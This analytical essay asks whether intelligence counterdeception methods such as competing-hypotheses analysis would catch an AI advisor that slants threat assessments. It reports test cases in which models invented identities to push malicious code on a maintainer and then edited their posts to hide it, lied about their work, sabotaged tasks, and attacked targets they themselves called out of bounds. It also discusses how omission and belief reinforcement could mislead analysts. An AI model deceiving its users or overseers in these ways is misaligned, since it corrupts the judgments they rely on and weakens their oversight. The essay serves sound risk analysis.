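# Whether intelligence counterdeception methods work against a deceptive AI advisor

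## What a deceptive AI advisor would be and where it would sit

Counterdeception is the branch of intelligence work that tries to detect deception and limit its effect. Intelligence services developed its methods for use against human deceivers, such as governments that stage false preparations for war and informants who secretly work for the other side. The same services now use AI systems for some of their own reading and writing, so an analyst could in principle be deceived by one of these systems. Whether the old methods would catch such a system is a hypothetical question, not one based on any known case of an AI system deceiving a government about a threat.

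Deception here means deliberately giving someone a false belief in order to gain from it. A deceiver can do this using only true facts, by choosing which ones to pass on. An AI advisor is an AI system that collects, summarises, ranks or interprets information for analysts or leaders.

### From collection to decision

A threat assessment is a judgment of what an adversary can do, what it intends and how soon it may act. Leaders can rarely form one from what they see themselves. In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both observation and interpretation to a service that can observe what they cannot.

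In a hypothetical case, a large army gathers in autumn along the border of a smaller neighbour, and a third government wants to know whether this is an exercise or preparation for an invasion.

Collection comes first. Case officers question an agent in the army's general staff, satellites photograph the camps, and listening stations record the radio traffic. Each of these routes is called a channel. Together they bring in far more than any staff can look at, and an AI system can select which few hundred images a person should open and in what order. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites press accounts of AI systems that already identify and rank targets in live military operations.

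Processing turns the raw material into transcripts, translations and labelled pictures that an analyst can read. A single word can matter here. An officer's remark on the radio might mean that the troops will stay until the exercise ends, or until the job is finished, and an analyst who does not know the language sees only the system's translation. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, in areas including data processing and translation.

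Then an analyst weighs the material and writes a judgment. An AI system can condense four hundred reports into two pages, propose an explanation and draft the text. The CIA wants its AI assistants to draft assessments, spot trends and verify findings, so similar systems may both write an assessment and check it. The agency has already produced one report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The article quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as expecting "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

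Briefing condenses the judgment again, to a page or a few minutes of talk, and whoever prepares the briefing decides what comes first and how confident it sounds. The decision comes next, and Ellis says that people will keep making the important ones. But if an AI system selected, translated and summarised the information and drafted the page a leader relies on, the leader carries out only the last step.

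A double agent, an informant who secretly serves the other side, usually controls one channel and cannot reach the satellite pictures or radio intercepts. An AI advisor that works at the processing stage or later handles material from every channel, so it could turn each one into a controlled channel, whose content the deceiver can write, alter or filter. This is an inference from how the work is organised. How far it holds depends on how much raw material analysts still read themselves, which public accounts of these programmes do not include.

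### How far governments have gone

Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks and that over 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. Both statements trace back to an official release from the War Department, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. It announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their systems on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for classified environments. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* dates the announcement to May 1, 2026. The department expects the systems to streamline data synthesis and support decision-making, and it lists intelligence as one of three areas they serve. On June 26, the department's digital and AI office reported more than 1.6 million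 GenAI.mil users (CDAO, 2026).

The user count is little evidence that staff use AI for threat assessments, though. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes GenAI.mil's use as unclassified, with tasks such as writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress. Pistillo and colleagues likewise place the agents that staff build on it at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. For evidence that AI is used in analysis, they rely on the Congressional Research Service, which reports its use across the department and the national security agencies for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. This establishes that AI is used for analysis, but not how much.

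Policy is moving toward faster adoption. By September 2026 the department had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, and an official told Fortune (2026) that an "AI-first" approach would change how the military thinks as well as how it fights. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the wider choice as a chance to get a second and third opinion. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026) reports CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, quotes the department's January strategy as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the objectives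 that people intend.

The Next Web reports that more than 580 Google employees objected in April to classified military work, arguing that Google cannot monitor how its AI is used on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. If they are right, a developer cannot monitor an advisor on such a network, so any monitoring would fall to the service that uses it.

### Deception, error, flattery and planted data

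A deceptive advisor is an AI advisor that slants its reports to pursue a goal its users do not share. Other faults can result in the same false statement reaching a leader. In the border case, for example, the briefing might describe the build-up as an exercise when the army plans to invade.

The advisor may simply have misread the officer's remark. Such a mistake isn't directed toward any result, and a better translator would fix it. Or the advisor may have flattered the analyst, who had typed "confirm that this is the annual exercise", by giving the answer the analyst wanted. It would then have slanted its answer the other way for a colleague with the opposite hunch. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in research published in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input affects how strongly models flatter users.

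A foreign state may also have fed the advisor false data, such as a forged training schedule that the system passed on unchanged. In that case the foreign state is the deceiver, and removing the forgery corrects the report. The distinction is less clear if the state tampers with the model itself, for instance by planting text in its training data. UK AISI's work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests this may be easier than researchers had thought. A model with a lasting slant from such tampering may behave much like a misaligned one, which pursues objectives other than those intended. CNAS makes the same point, and adds that misalignment can arise in training without an adversary.

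The deceptive advisor, by contrast, translated the remark correctly and then left it out, or ranked it fortieth, because a briefing with the conclusion "exercise" serves its goal. Replacing the analyst or removing every forgery would not correct the slant. Making the advisor more capable would not help either. CNAS notes that better capabilities tend to fix an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one worse, and that a misaligned system may perform well in testing because its wrong objective happens to produce answers that look right there.

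The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a machine, but a workable sign of deliberate deception is a contradiction between what a model tells its user and its chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. CNAS reports such contradictions from OpenAI's GPT-5 in tests on conversations that resembled ordinary use. The model fabricated facts and citations and claimed to have done things it had not done. In these cases an assistant deceived its user, as a deceptive advisor would, but inventing a citation is very different from consistently slanting advice about a threat. An omission is even weaker evidence, because national security work requires systems to withhold information from people without the right clearance, and an advisor that leaves something out may be working as intended.

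### The comparison with human insiders

In their memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments already have a category for this danger, the insider. They summarise US policy as defining an insider risk by authorised access and actions that can damage national security, with no requirement of malice. AI models on classified networks have that access. Their evidence for the damaging actions comes mostly from experiments in which models leaked information on their own initiative, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about what they had done. Most insider rules refer to "a person", so they don't cover models. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test models under realistic conditions, monitor them continuously and limit what they can do, as it does with cleared staff.

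The comparison is useful, but it omits the harm that matters most here, slanted assessments. The paper lists only leaks, accidental spills, sabotage and theft. One of its human examples is Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She is probably the nearest human counterpart to a deceptive advisor, because an analyst's product is the assessment itself, yet the paper cites her only for the secrets she could reach. Slanting an assessment need not involve removing any files, so a programme that watches for unusual downloads and transfers would have nothing to detect.

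They also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes too far. Vetting looks into a person's debts, grievances and foreign contacts, and a model has none of these. But a service can run a model on the same material a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody could do with Montes. They also caution that models may not behave in deployment as they do in controlled adversarial settings. Their argument shows that an AI advisor would have the opportunity to deceive, but the evidence on whether it would be inclined to comes from how current models behave.

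### What current models have done

The most closely studied incident comes from a test of hacking ability in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge across seven models. In 10 of them, the AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

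Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But the institute had left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt made the task look impossible to solve in the intended way. The invented identities most resemble intelligence work, because they made one actor look like several people who agreed.

UK AISI followed this in October with an account of why it happened, given in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers stopped the model just before the attack and edited the summary of past work that it relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on, with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the target. With about four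 additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people.

The model deceived only a stranger, and did so in service of the task its testers had set, whereas a deceptive advisor would mislead its own users about the substance of their work. Järviniemi and colleagues also say that they have no evidence on how far the behaviour extends beyond cyber security challenges. If the gap between the model's answers and its conduct did extend to advice, an advisor might correctly tell an analyst that omitting a report would mislead the minister, and then omit that report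 from the briefing.

Their other finding makes the definition of deception harder to apply. When the models addressed whether the maintainer was real, they often gave reasons that did not support their conclusion. The researchers sorted the clearly invalid reasons into 15 types, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the models were drawn toward finishing the task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect. If an advisor had this fault, its working text and its report would not contradict each other, because both would be biased in the same direction. Its behaviour would fall somewhere between error and deception, and a monitor that reads the working text could easily fail to flag it.

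The conduct varies widely between models. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while six other models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's later models did far better, but they also recognised more often that they were in a test. The War Department's agreements cover eight companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic.

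Other experiments come closer to showing models misleading users. In tests from April 2026, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier model to produce output that was misleading relative to its chain of thought, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material. Those were also experimental scenarios, and none involved a threat assessment.

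Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, has tested models on threat assessment, but as national leaders rather than advisors. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, so comparing the signal with the action measures bluffing directly. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and at high levels 60% did. Its opponents did not adapt, although they could consult a record of past moves that showed the pattern.

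Payne reads this as the deliberate building of trust for later use. The rules partly explain the behavior, since they had each player declare its intention separately from its action and allowed the two to differ. The target was also an opponent whom the player was supposed to beat. The games show that these models, which stronger ones had replaced by late 2026, could exploit a reputation, but the games do not show a model deceiving the government it serves. In a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) argues that the findings still matter because such models are starting to offer decision support to human strategists.

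Two of his other results also matter for advisors that aren't deceptive. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, where it escalated much further, so a trial without time pressure would have been a poor guide to its behavior in a crisis. And no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival. An advisor with that leaning could harm a leader by pushing them toward escalation, even if it were sincere and had no hidden goal.

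### Four methods and five advantages

Intelligence services have four main methods they could use against a deceptive advisor. States have used versions of these methods for decades, but planned deception has still usually succeeded. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts score each item of evidence against every explanation and favour the one with the least evidence against it. Independent confirmation means looking for agreement between sources whose errors do not share a cause. Source validation means checking a source's access, record, motives and freedom from hostile control. In red teaming, a group challenges a judgment or reasons as the adversary would.

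The five advantages usually attributed to an AI deceiver are inferred from how such systems work, and no intelligence service has published measurements of them. Speed would let it rewrite a file of summaries while an analyst was still checking the first. Scale would let copies of one model serve thousands of desks at once, while a double agent has a handful of handlers. Consistency would keep its accounts in agreement, whereas human liars forget what they said and to whom. Access to many channels would let it give the analyst the same slant in an agent's report, an intercept and a satellite picture caption. Knowledge of the analysts' methods, which services and scholars have published for decades, would let it shape the evidence to pass the checks it expects.

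## Why deception usually succeeds, and why suspicion alone does not stop it

### The historical record

Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, found 68 major attacks in sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968 that opened with surprise, deception or both. Drawing on this work, Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, reported that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where an attacker tried it, and that 79% of the cases exploited something the target already believed.

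The tables in *Stratagem* give a slightly lower rate. Attackers used deception in 57 of the 68 cases and achieved surprise in 50 of those, or 88%. Two of the other seven were phases of Germany's plan to invade Britain, in which the deception worked but no landing took place. Counting them as successes makes 52 of 57, or 91%, which is probably where Heuer's figure comes from. No attacker kept its plans completely secret, and the target had some warning in every case, but attackers usually achieved surprise anyway.

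A deceiver can surprise a target without gaining from it. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, point out that a deceiver has to change what the target believes, then what it does, and then benefit from the result. People often call a deception successful when it has only changed the target's belief. Whaley's casualty figures suggest that attackers did benefit. With the most extreme tenth of battles left out, attackers who combined deception with surprise inflicted on average 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 2.0 for surprise without deception and 1.1 with neither.

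*Deception Maxims* (1980), a CIA-sponsored study, used a larger set of 232 engagements. Surprise followed 106 of the 110 deceptions that fitted the target's beliefs (96%) and 17 of the 21 that did not (81%). *Deception Maxims* calls this lesson Magruder's principle: it is generally easier to maintain a target's belief than to change it. The difference between the two rates rests on only eight failures, four in each group.

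These collections probably overstate how often deception works. *Deception Maxims* notes that it lacks the plans that never led to a battle. A commander who learns that the enemy has seen through a ruse may call off the attack, which then never appears in a list of engagements. Whaley's method adds another bias. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalls that about halfway through the research he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. He was therefore more likely to miss a ruse that fooled nobody than one that worked. He also warns that his collection has far too few battles with neither surprise nor deception, so it can't show how often attackers would have achieved surprise without deception.

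The true success rate is probably below 90%, and nobody can tell from these data how far below. Still, it would be as low as 50% only if historians had missed 43 failed deceptions besides the seven Whaley found.

### How a belief outlives the evidence

Heuer, a former CIA officer who devised ACH, attributes this record to how people handle evidence. An analyst usually starts on a problem when the facts are few and unclear, and leaders want an answer within two or three days. The first judgment therefore rests mostly on expectations about how such events normally go. In the border case, if the army has exercised every autumn for years, the analyst reports another exercise.

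That early look can impair later judgment. Heuer cites Bruner and Potter (1964), who found that people who first see an image blurred have more trouble recognising it even after it sharpens. A minister who first looks at the border a month later, with better information, may see the situation more clearly than the analyst who has watched it throughout.

The rest of the evidence then arrives piece by piece. A field hospital appears one week, fuel trucks the next, and then the army cancels leave. Each item could be part of an exercise, and the analyst never considers them all together. American analysts described working this way before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, according to the intelligence community's post-mortem. They said they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and produced assessments as if on an assembly line. Once a judgment is in writing, the analyst and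 the agency also have a stake in defending it.

When a fact doesn't fit what people believe, they usually find a reason to set it aside. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that the others would look more genuine. The Germans refused to believe he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

Two other habits make people more confident in a belief than they should be. People tend to sort reports into reliable and unreliable and then forget the remaining doubt. If a conclusion depends on three reports, each with an independent 80% chance of being accurate, the chance that all three are right is about 51%, but an analyst who has accepted each report may treat the conclusion as settled. People also overlook missing information. Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) showed some participants a full diagram of the ways a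 complex system could fail and showed others a version with parts left out. The second group missed the gaps, which should have been easy to spot, and their judgments suffered. Heuer concludes that omitting information is less risky for a deceiver than inventing it.

Finally, a belief can survive the loss of the evidence that created it. Ross and colleagues (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told them at random that they were doing well or badly. The researchers then explained that this feedback meant nothing. The participants still kept their impressions of how well they had done, and so did people who had only watched. Heuer expects the same when a service learns that the enemy controls one of its agents. The agent's handler can keep believing what the reports led him to believe, either by deciding that they were true anyway or by doubting the evidence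 against the agent.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Heuer repeated several of them informally with intelligence analysts and got the same results, but he acknowledges that it is hard to prove that one of these habits caused any particular historical failure.

### More information and more suspicion

Heuer gives reasons to doubt that better intelligence collection would stop deception from succeeding. In the experiments he reviews, extra information generally left people's accuracy unchanged but made them much more confident, because they fitted each new fact into the explanation they already held. He accepts that a really telling fact can change an estimate, but doubts that better sensors would supply many such facts about a government's intentions. Years of American investment had improved the answers to narrow questions but done little for estimates of intentions.

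Suspicion can make an analyst easier to deceive. An analyst on guard against deception begins to doubt all the evidence and so relies more on what they already believed. When they try to work out which reports the enemy planted, they naturally suspect the ones that don't fit that belief. If the deceiver has been reinforcing the belief, those are the true reports. In the border case, a suspicious analyst might dismiss the report of cancelled leave as a plant and accept the forged training schedule.

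Heuer concedes that a warning can help someone who has never considered deception, because it may lead them to something they overlooked. But Daniel and colleagues report that victims who know deception is possible still tend to favour their first hypothesis. Whaley dismisses calls for "constant alertness" as useless because they don't tell anyone how to avoid being fooled. He ranks the British among the most masterful deceivers of the Second World War, but their experience did not protect them. He estimates that Hitler kept about 25 British divisions waiting at home for some 18 months by pretending he still meant to invade.

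The most striking evidence against relying on suspicion comes from ten cases in Whaley's collection in which the target obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. Five sets were fakes, and the targets believed all of them. These included the haversack of false papers that a British officer planted before the Third Battle of Gaza in 1917, and the papers that British intelligence placed on a corpse in 1943 to hide the coming invasion of Sicily. The other five were genuine papers that the attackers had lost, and the targets accepted only one, the plan for Germany's 1942 summer offensive in Russia. They rejected the other four, which concerned Warsaw in 1920, Belgium and France in 1940, and the Soviet Union in 1941.

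The targets were right in only one of the ten cases, while tossing a coin would have given about five right answers. But the sample is tiny, and the Belgian and French cases belong to the same German offensive. Whaley also drew all ten cases from operations that involved surprise or deception. A defender who believes a genuine plan will usually be ready for the attack, so the battle may never enter such a collection. The four-in-five figure therefore probably exaggerates how often people reject a true plan.

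The fakes succeeded with old tricks. The corpse was a variation on the haversack, and a Roman writer had already credited Philip of Macedon with a similar ruse. Whaley argues that success depends on whether the source seems credible and the contents fit what the target expects. A forger can write a plan to fit those expectations, whereas a genuine plan may contradict them.

Suspicion can also lead a service to see a threat in a peace offer. In November 1977 President Sadat of Egypt announced that he would visit Jerusalem, and Israeli military intelligence judged that the visit was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty 16 months later. Heuer notes that people remember successful deceptions more easily than the many occasions when nobody tried one, so they overestimate how common deception is. Once they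 assume deception, they can make almost any evidence fit. He suspects that such mistakes are common and that historians seldom study them.

Abraham Ben-Zvi (1976) proposed a different correction, which was to give specific signs of an attack more weight than general assumptions about the enemy. He had studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, and found that leaders had discounted such signs in each one. Heuer thought the advice reasonable but pointed out that Ben-Zvi had left out the times when leaders rightly dismissed alarming signs as bluff. Following the advice everywhere would produce more false alarms, which do further harm. In Whaley's data, false alerts preceded 17 of 102 surprises but only 3 of 61 operations without surprise. In at least five of the 17, some of the early warnings had been correct but the attacker had postponed, so good sources lost credibility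 just before they gave their final warning.

### What carries over to an AI advisor

None of this evidence concerns machines, so applying it to an AI advisor is inference. The value of knowing what the target believes carries over best. Military planners had to work out what an enemy command expected and then look for signs that it had accepted the false story. Daniel and colleagues identify this feedback as a key element in successful deception. An AI advisor in daily use could get it from the analyst's questions, corrections to drafts and choice of reports to open. For example, an analyst who types "confirm that this is the annual exercise" reveals which belief a deceiver should reinforce.

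The advisor could deceive the analyst without controlling everything the analyst sees. Jones's Lemma holds that deception gets harder as the target gains more channels, but Heuer's account suggests that analysts will explain away much of what arrives through channels the advisor doesn't control. People also have difficulty noticing what is missing, which the advisor could exploit by ranking the officer's remark fortieth. If the service discovered the slant and removed the system, the people it had briefed for two years would keep the impressions they had formed and could no longer say which of their views had come from it.

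However, reinforcing existing beliefs would be harder for a deceptive advisor with many users. Among a hundred analysts, the conclusion it promotes will fit what some already believe and contradict the views of others. If it adjusts its story for each of them, they may compare its answers and notice the inconsistency.

The analogy is weaker when the advisor's goal requires leaders to fear something they don't yet fear. The advisor can rely on their existing belief that this is an exercise if its goal is served by the third government doing nothing about the border. If the goal requires the government to mobilise, the advisor has to overturn that belief, and the habits that usually help a deceiver now protect the target. Heuer thought changing a belief was much harder than reinforcing one. He thought a deceiver should open with strong, obvious evidence that forces people to take the new idea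 seriously, and follow it quickly with more, because hints that come too early are likely to be ignored or forgotten. Misjudging how the target will read a message matters little when the message confirms a belief, but it can ruin an attempt to change one.

This protection is limited. Most of the deceptions in *Deception Maxims* that did not fit the target's beliefs still achieved surprise, although planners presumably tried these harder deceptions only when they saw a good chance of success. An AI advisor would also have more control over timing than most human deceivers, because it could decide what an analyst reads and when.

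A deceptive AI advisor might not need to persuade anyone, either. Daniel and colleagues distinguish deceptions that make the target sure of something false from those that only add to its confusion. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies threatened invasions at points from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them more in France. An advisor that failed to convince leaders an invasion was coming might still leave them uncertain enough to put their forces on alert.

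Some fears also take little effort to create. Heuer argues that people attribute a rival's unwelcome actions to its character and overlook the pressures it faces, so they see it as more hostile than it is. He adds that staff whose job is to watch for an attack tend to overestimate how likely one is. Exaggerating the threat from an old enemy would therefore be easier than making leaders afraid of a state they trust, because it would mostly reinforce what they already believe.

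Military deceptions also had to last only until the attack revealed the truth. An AI advisor consulted regularly would have to keep slanting its advice undetected while events showed whether its earlier judgments were right, and the success rate for single attacks doesn't measure how often that would work. Events would expose a false reassurance most clearly, because the invasion would come. A false alarm could last longer, because leaders who mobilise against an attack that nobody had planned may take the quiet that follows as proof that mobilising worked.

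## Testing competing hypotheses

Suspicion fails partly because analysts test each report against only the explanation they already hold. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), they test it against every explanation at once. Heuer described the procedure in a book chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999). Skiadas (2025) notes in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* that it remains in common use.

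### Heuer's eight steps

Analysts begin by listing the hypotheses. Heuer wants people with different backgrounds to do this together, because psychologists have found that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and nobody can choose an explanation that isn't on the list. He distinguishes disproved hypotheses, which have evidence against them, from unproven ones, which have no evidence for them, and says analysts should keep the unproven ones. His example is deception by an adversary. A well-run deception leaves little evidence, so analysts shouldn't dismiss the possibility until they have disproved it, or have at least searched systematically for evidence and found none.

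In the second step they list the evidence, along with their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't seen. In the third they draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They work along each row, asking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. A small matrix for the border case might look like this, with a minus for evidence that counts against a hypothesis:

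| Evidence | Annual exercise | Invasion with no cover story | Invasion disguised as an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops gather near the border | + | + | + |
| A field hospital appears and the army cancels leave | + | + | + |
| A training schedule announces an exercise | + | − | + |
| An officer says the troops will stay until the job is finished | − | + | + |

An item of evidence is useful only if the marks in its row differ. Heuer compares an item with identical marks to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. The troops, the hospital and the cancelled leave fit all three hypotheses, so in the fourth step the analysts move them to a separate list. They also reword any hypothesis that needs it.

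In the fifth step, analysts work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Pluses matter much less, since anyone can list plenty of evidence that fits a reasonable explanation. Heuer calls this ranking rough and leaves the decision to the analyst.

The sixth step deals most directly with deception. The analysts identify the few items their conclusion depends on and ask what would follow if those items were wrong. They consider whether a foreign government knew of the sources and could have manipulated them, and they may go back to the original material instead of trusting someone else's interpretation. In the last two steps, they report how likely every hypothesis is, not only the one they favour, and name in advance future events that would suggest their conclusion was wrong, so that those events are harder to explain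 away later.

Heuer illustrates ACH with India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would have considered the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would have had to ask whether they could expect to see evidence if that were true. His argument is plausible, although he made it after India had tested.

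In the border matrix, the disguised invasion has no minuses, while each of the other hypotheses has one. This is not evidence that the army is disguising anything, because a hypothesis that includes deception can accommodate almost any item and so will tend to have the fewest minuses whether or not anyone is deceiving. Heuer suggests an optional scale for how easily someone could fake or conceal each item, which would rightly reduce the weight of the training schedule. The count would still leave out how rare disguised invasions are.

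### Evidence that would appear anyway

Stech and Elsässer, who worked at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the US government, worried in *Midway Revisited* (2004) that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) could make analysts easier to deceive. To judge how likely a hypothesis is given a piece of evidence, an analyst needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Stech and Elsässer argue that ACH doesn't direct attention to the second probability. A deceiver can exploit this by staging something that often accompanies an action but isn't necessary for it.

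Stech and Elsässer give the example of an intelligence service that detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. They describe krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so the analyst infers that the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. (Krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing spent reactor fuel, but the logic is the same.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country with many pipelines the gas could easily turn up without a weapons programme. A government might even release it deliberately as a cheap way to deter its neighbours.

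Figures invented for this report show the size of the error. Suppose the prior probability of a weapons programme, before anyone detects the gas, is 10%, and the gas would turn up 90% of the time with a programme and 50% of the time without one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.8, so detecting the gas raises the probability of a programme from 10% to about 17%.

Stech and Elsässer's objection is a little unfair to Heuer. They condensed his eight steps to five, and their version drops the comparison of each item of evidence against all the hypotheses. An analyst making that comparison would ask whether krypton is also consistent with leaky pipelines, which is roughly the question Stech and Elsässer want asked. Heuer even suggests replacing the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. But the comparison covers only the hypotheses on the list,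 so it fails if nobody has thought of pipelines. The criticism is also right that ACH has no step for base rates.

Their revised method, ACH-CD, adds deception to the list of hypotheses. For each item of evidence and each hypothesis, analysts estimate the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Software then ranks possible observations by likelihood ratio. Collectors should look for those at the top, including things whose absence would be revealing, and can ignore those with a ratio near 1. Estimating the probabilities takes the most time. With 18 items of evidence and three hypotheses, analysts would have to estimate 108 probabilities, and a busy office would be tempted to give that work to an AI system.

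ACH-CD also tries to distinguish one bad source from coordinated deception. A broken sensor or a greedy informant is unlikely to distort reports from different collectors in a consistent pattern, whereas a state hiding an attack must distort many reports in the same direction. This test would be weaker with an AI advisor, because a system that processes every channel could make the same unintentional mistake in all of them, and the consistent pattern would then look like deception.

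### The Midway reconstruction

Stech and Elsässer applied the method to the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. The Japanese planners expected their invasion of Midway Island to surprise the Americans, who would then send their carriers to retake it. But American codebreakers had pieced together most of the plan. The US Navy prepared an ambush and used false radio traffic to make the Japanese believe its carriers were still in the South Pacific.

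The reconstruction starts with prior probabilities of 70% for the response the Japanese expected, 20% for the Americans staying away, 9% for an ambush and 1% for anything else. Stech and Elsässer then add the evidence Japan had before the battle, which raises the probability of an ambush to 70% by the end of May and 98% by 3 June, the day before the fighting.

This does not show that ACH-CD would have warned Japan. Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle had ended when they chose the evidence and assigned a probability to each item. According to a chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, anyone who evaluates past analysis is using hindsight, and participants in experiments could not overcome such biases even after psychologists had explained them. The evidence list includes a Japanese scout's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle, about two hours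 before American dive-bombers struck.

Stech and Elsässer's simple tallies are much less impressive than the 98%. In their ordinary ACH table, six items count against the Americans staying away, seven against an ambush and nine against the response that Japan expected. An analyst following Heuer's rule would therefore have favoured the wrong answer. In the ACH-CD table, the ambush does best, with seven items against it and eight against the Americans staying away. Without the sighting on the morning of the battle, those two hypotheses would tie at seven. The rise to 98% depends on the probabilities they supplied.

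A more modest claim in the paper holds up better. The Japanese had considered the possibility of an ambush in their war games, but they took up the hypotheses one at a time. Either version of ACH would instead have made them weigh all the evidence against all the hypotheses together.

### Five alarming reports

In the Midway case the deceiver was the enemy. The calculation changes when the suspect is the system that supplies the reports.

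Suppose analysts receive five alarming reports about a rival. Each has a probability of 0.6 if the rival is preparing to strike and 0.2 if it is only holding exercises, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243. A prior of 1% for a strike means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 243 gives odds of 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%.

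Now add the hypothesis that the rival is exercising and the AI advisor is producing the alarm. All five reports would then be certain to appear. Give this hypothesis a prior of 2%, which leaves 97% for an exercise with an honest advisor. The analysts multiply each prior by the probability of seeing all five reports:

- Strike: 0.01 × 0.6⁵ = 0.00078
- Exercise, honest advisor: 0.97 × 0.2⁵ = 0.00031
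- Exercise, deceptive advisor: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

The strike accounts for only about 4% of the total. The evidence is unchanged, and the result depends almost entirely on the prior for deception:

| Prior for a deceptive advisor | Strike | Exercise, honest advisor | Exercise, deceptive advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 71% | 29% | – |
| 0.01% | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| 2% | 4% | 1% | 95% |

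The probability of a strike falls below 50% once the prior probability of deception exceeds about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Nobody can measure that prior with nearly enough precision. AI advisors have been in use so briefly that the absence of known cases of deception is compatible with a prior of either 0.01% or 2%, and misconduct rates in experiments vary too much to narrow the range. Leaving deception out of the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because it amounts to setting the prior at zero.

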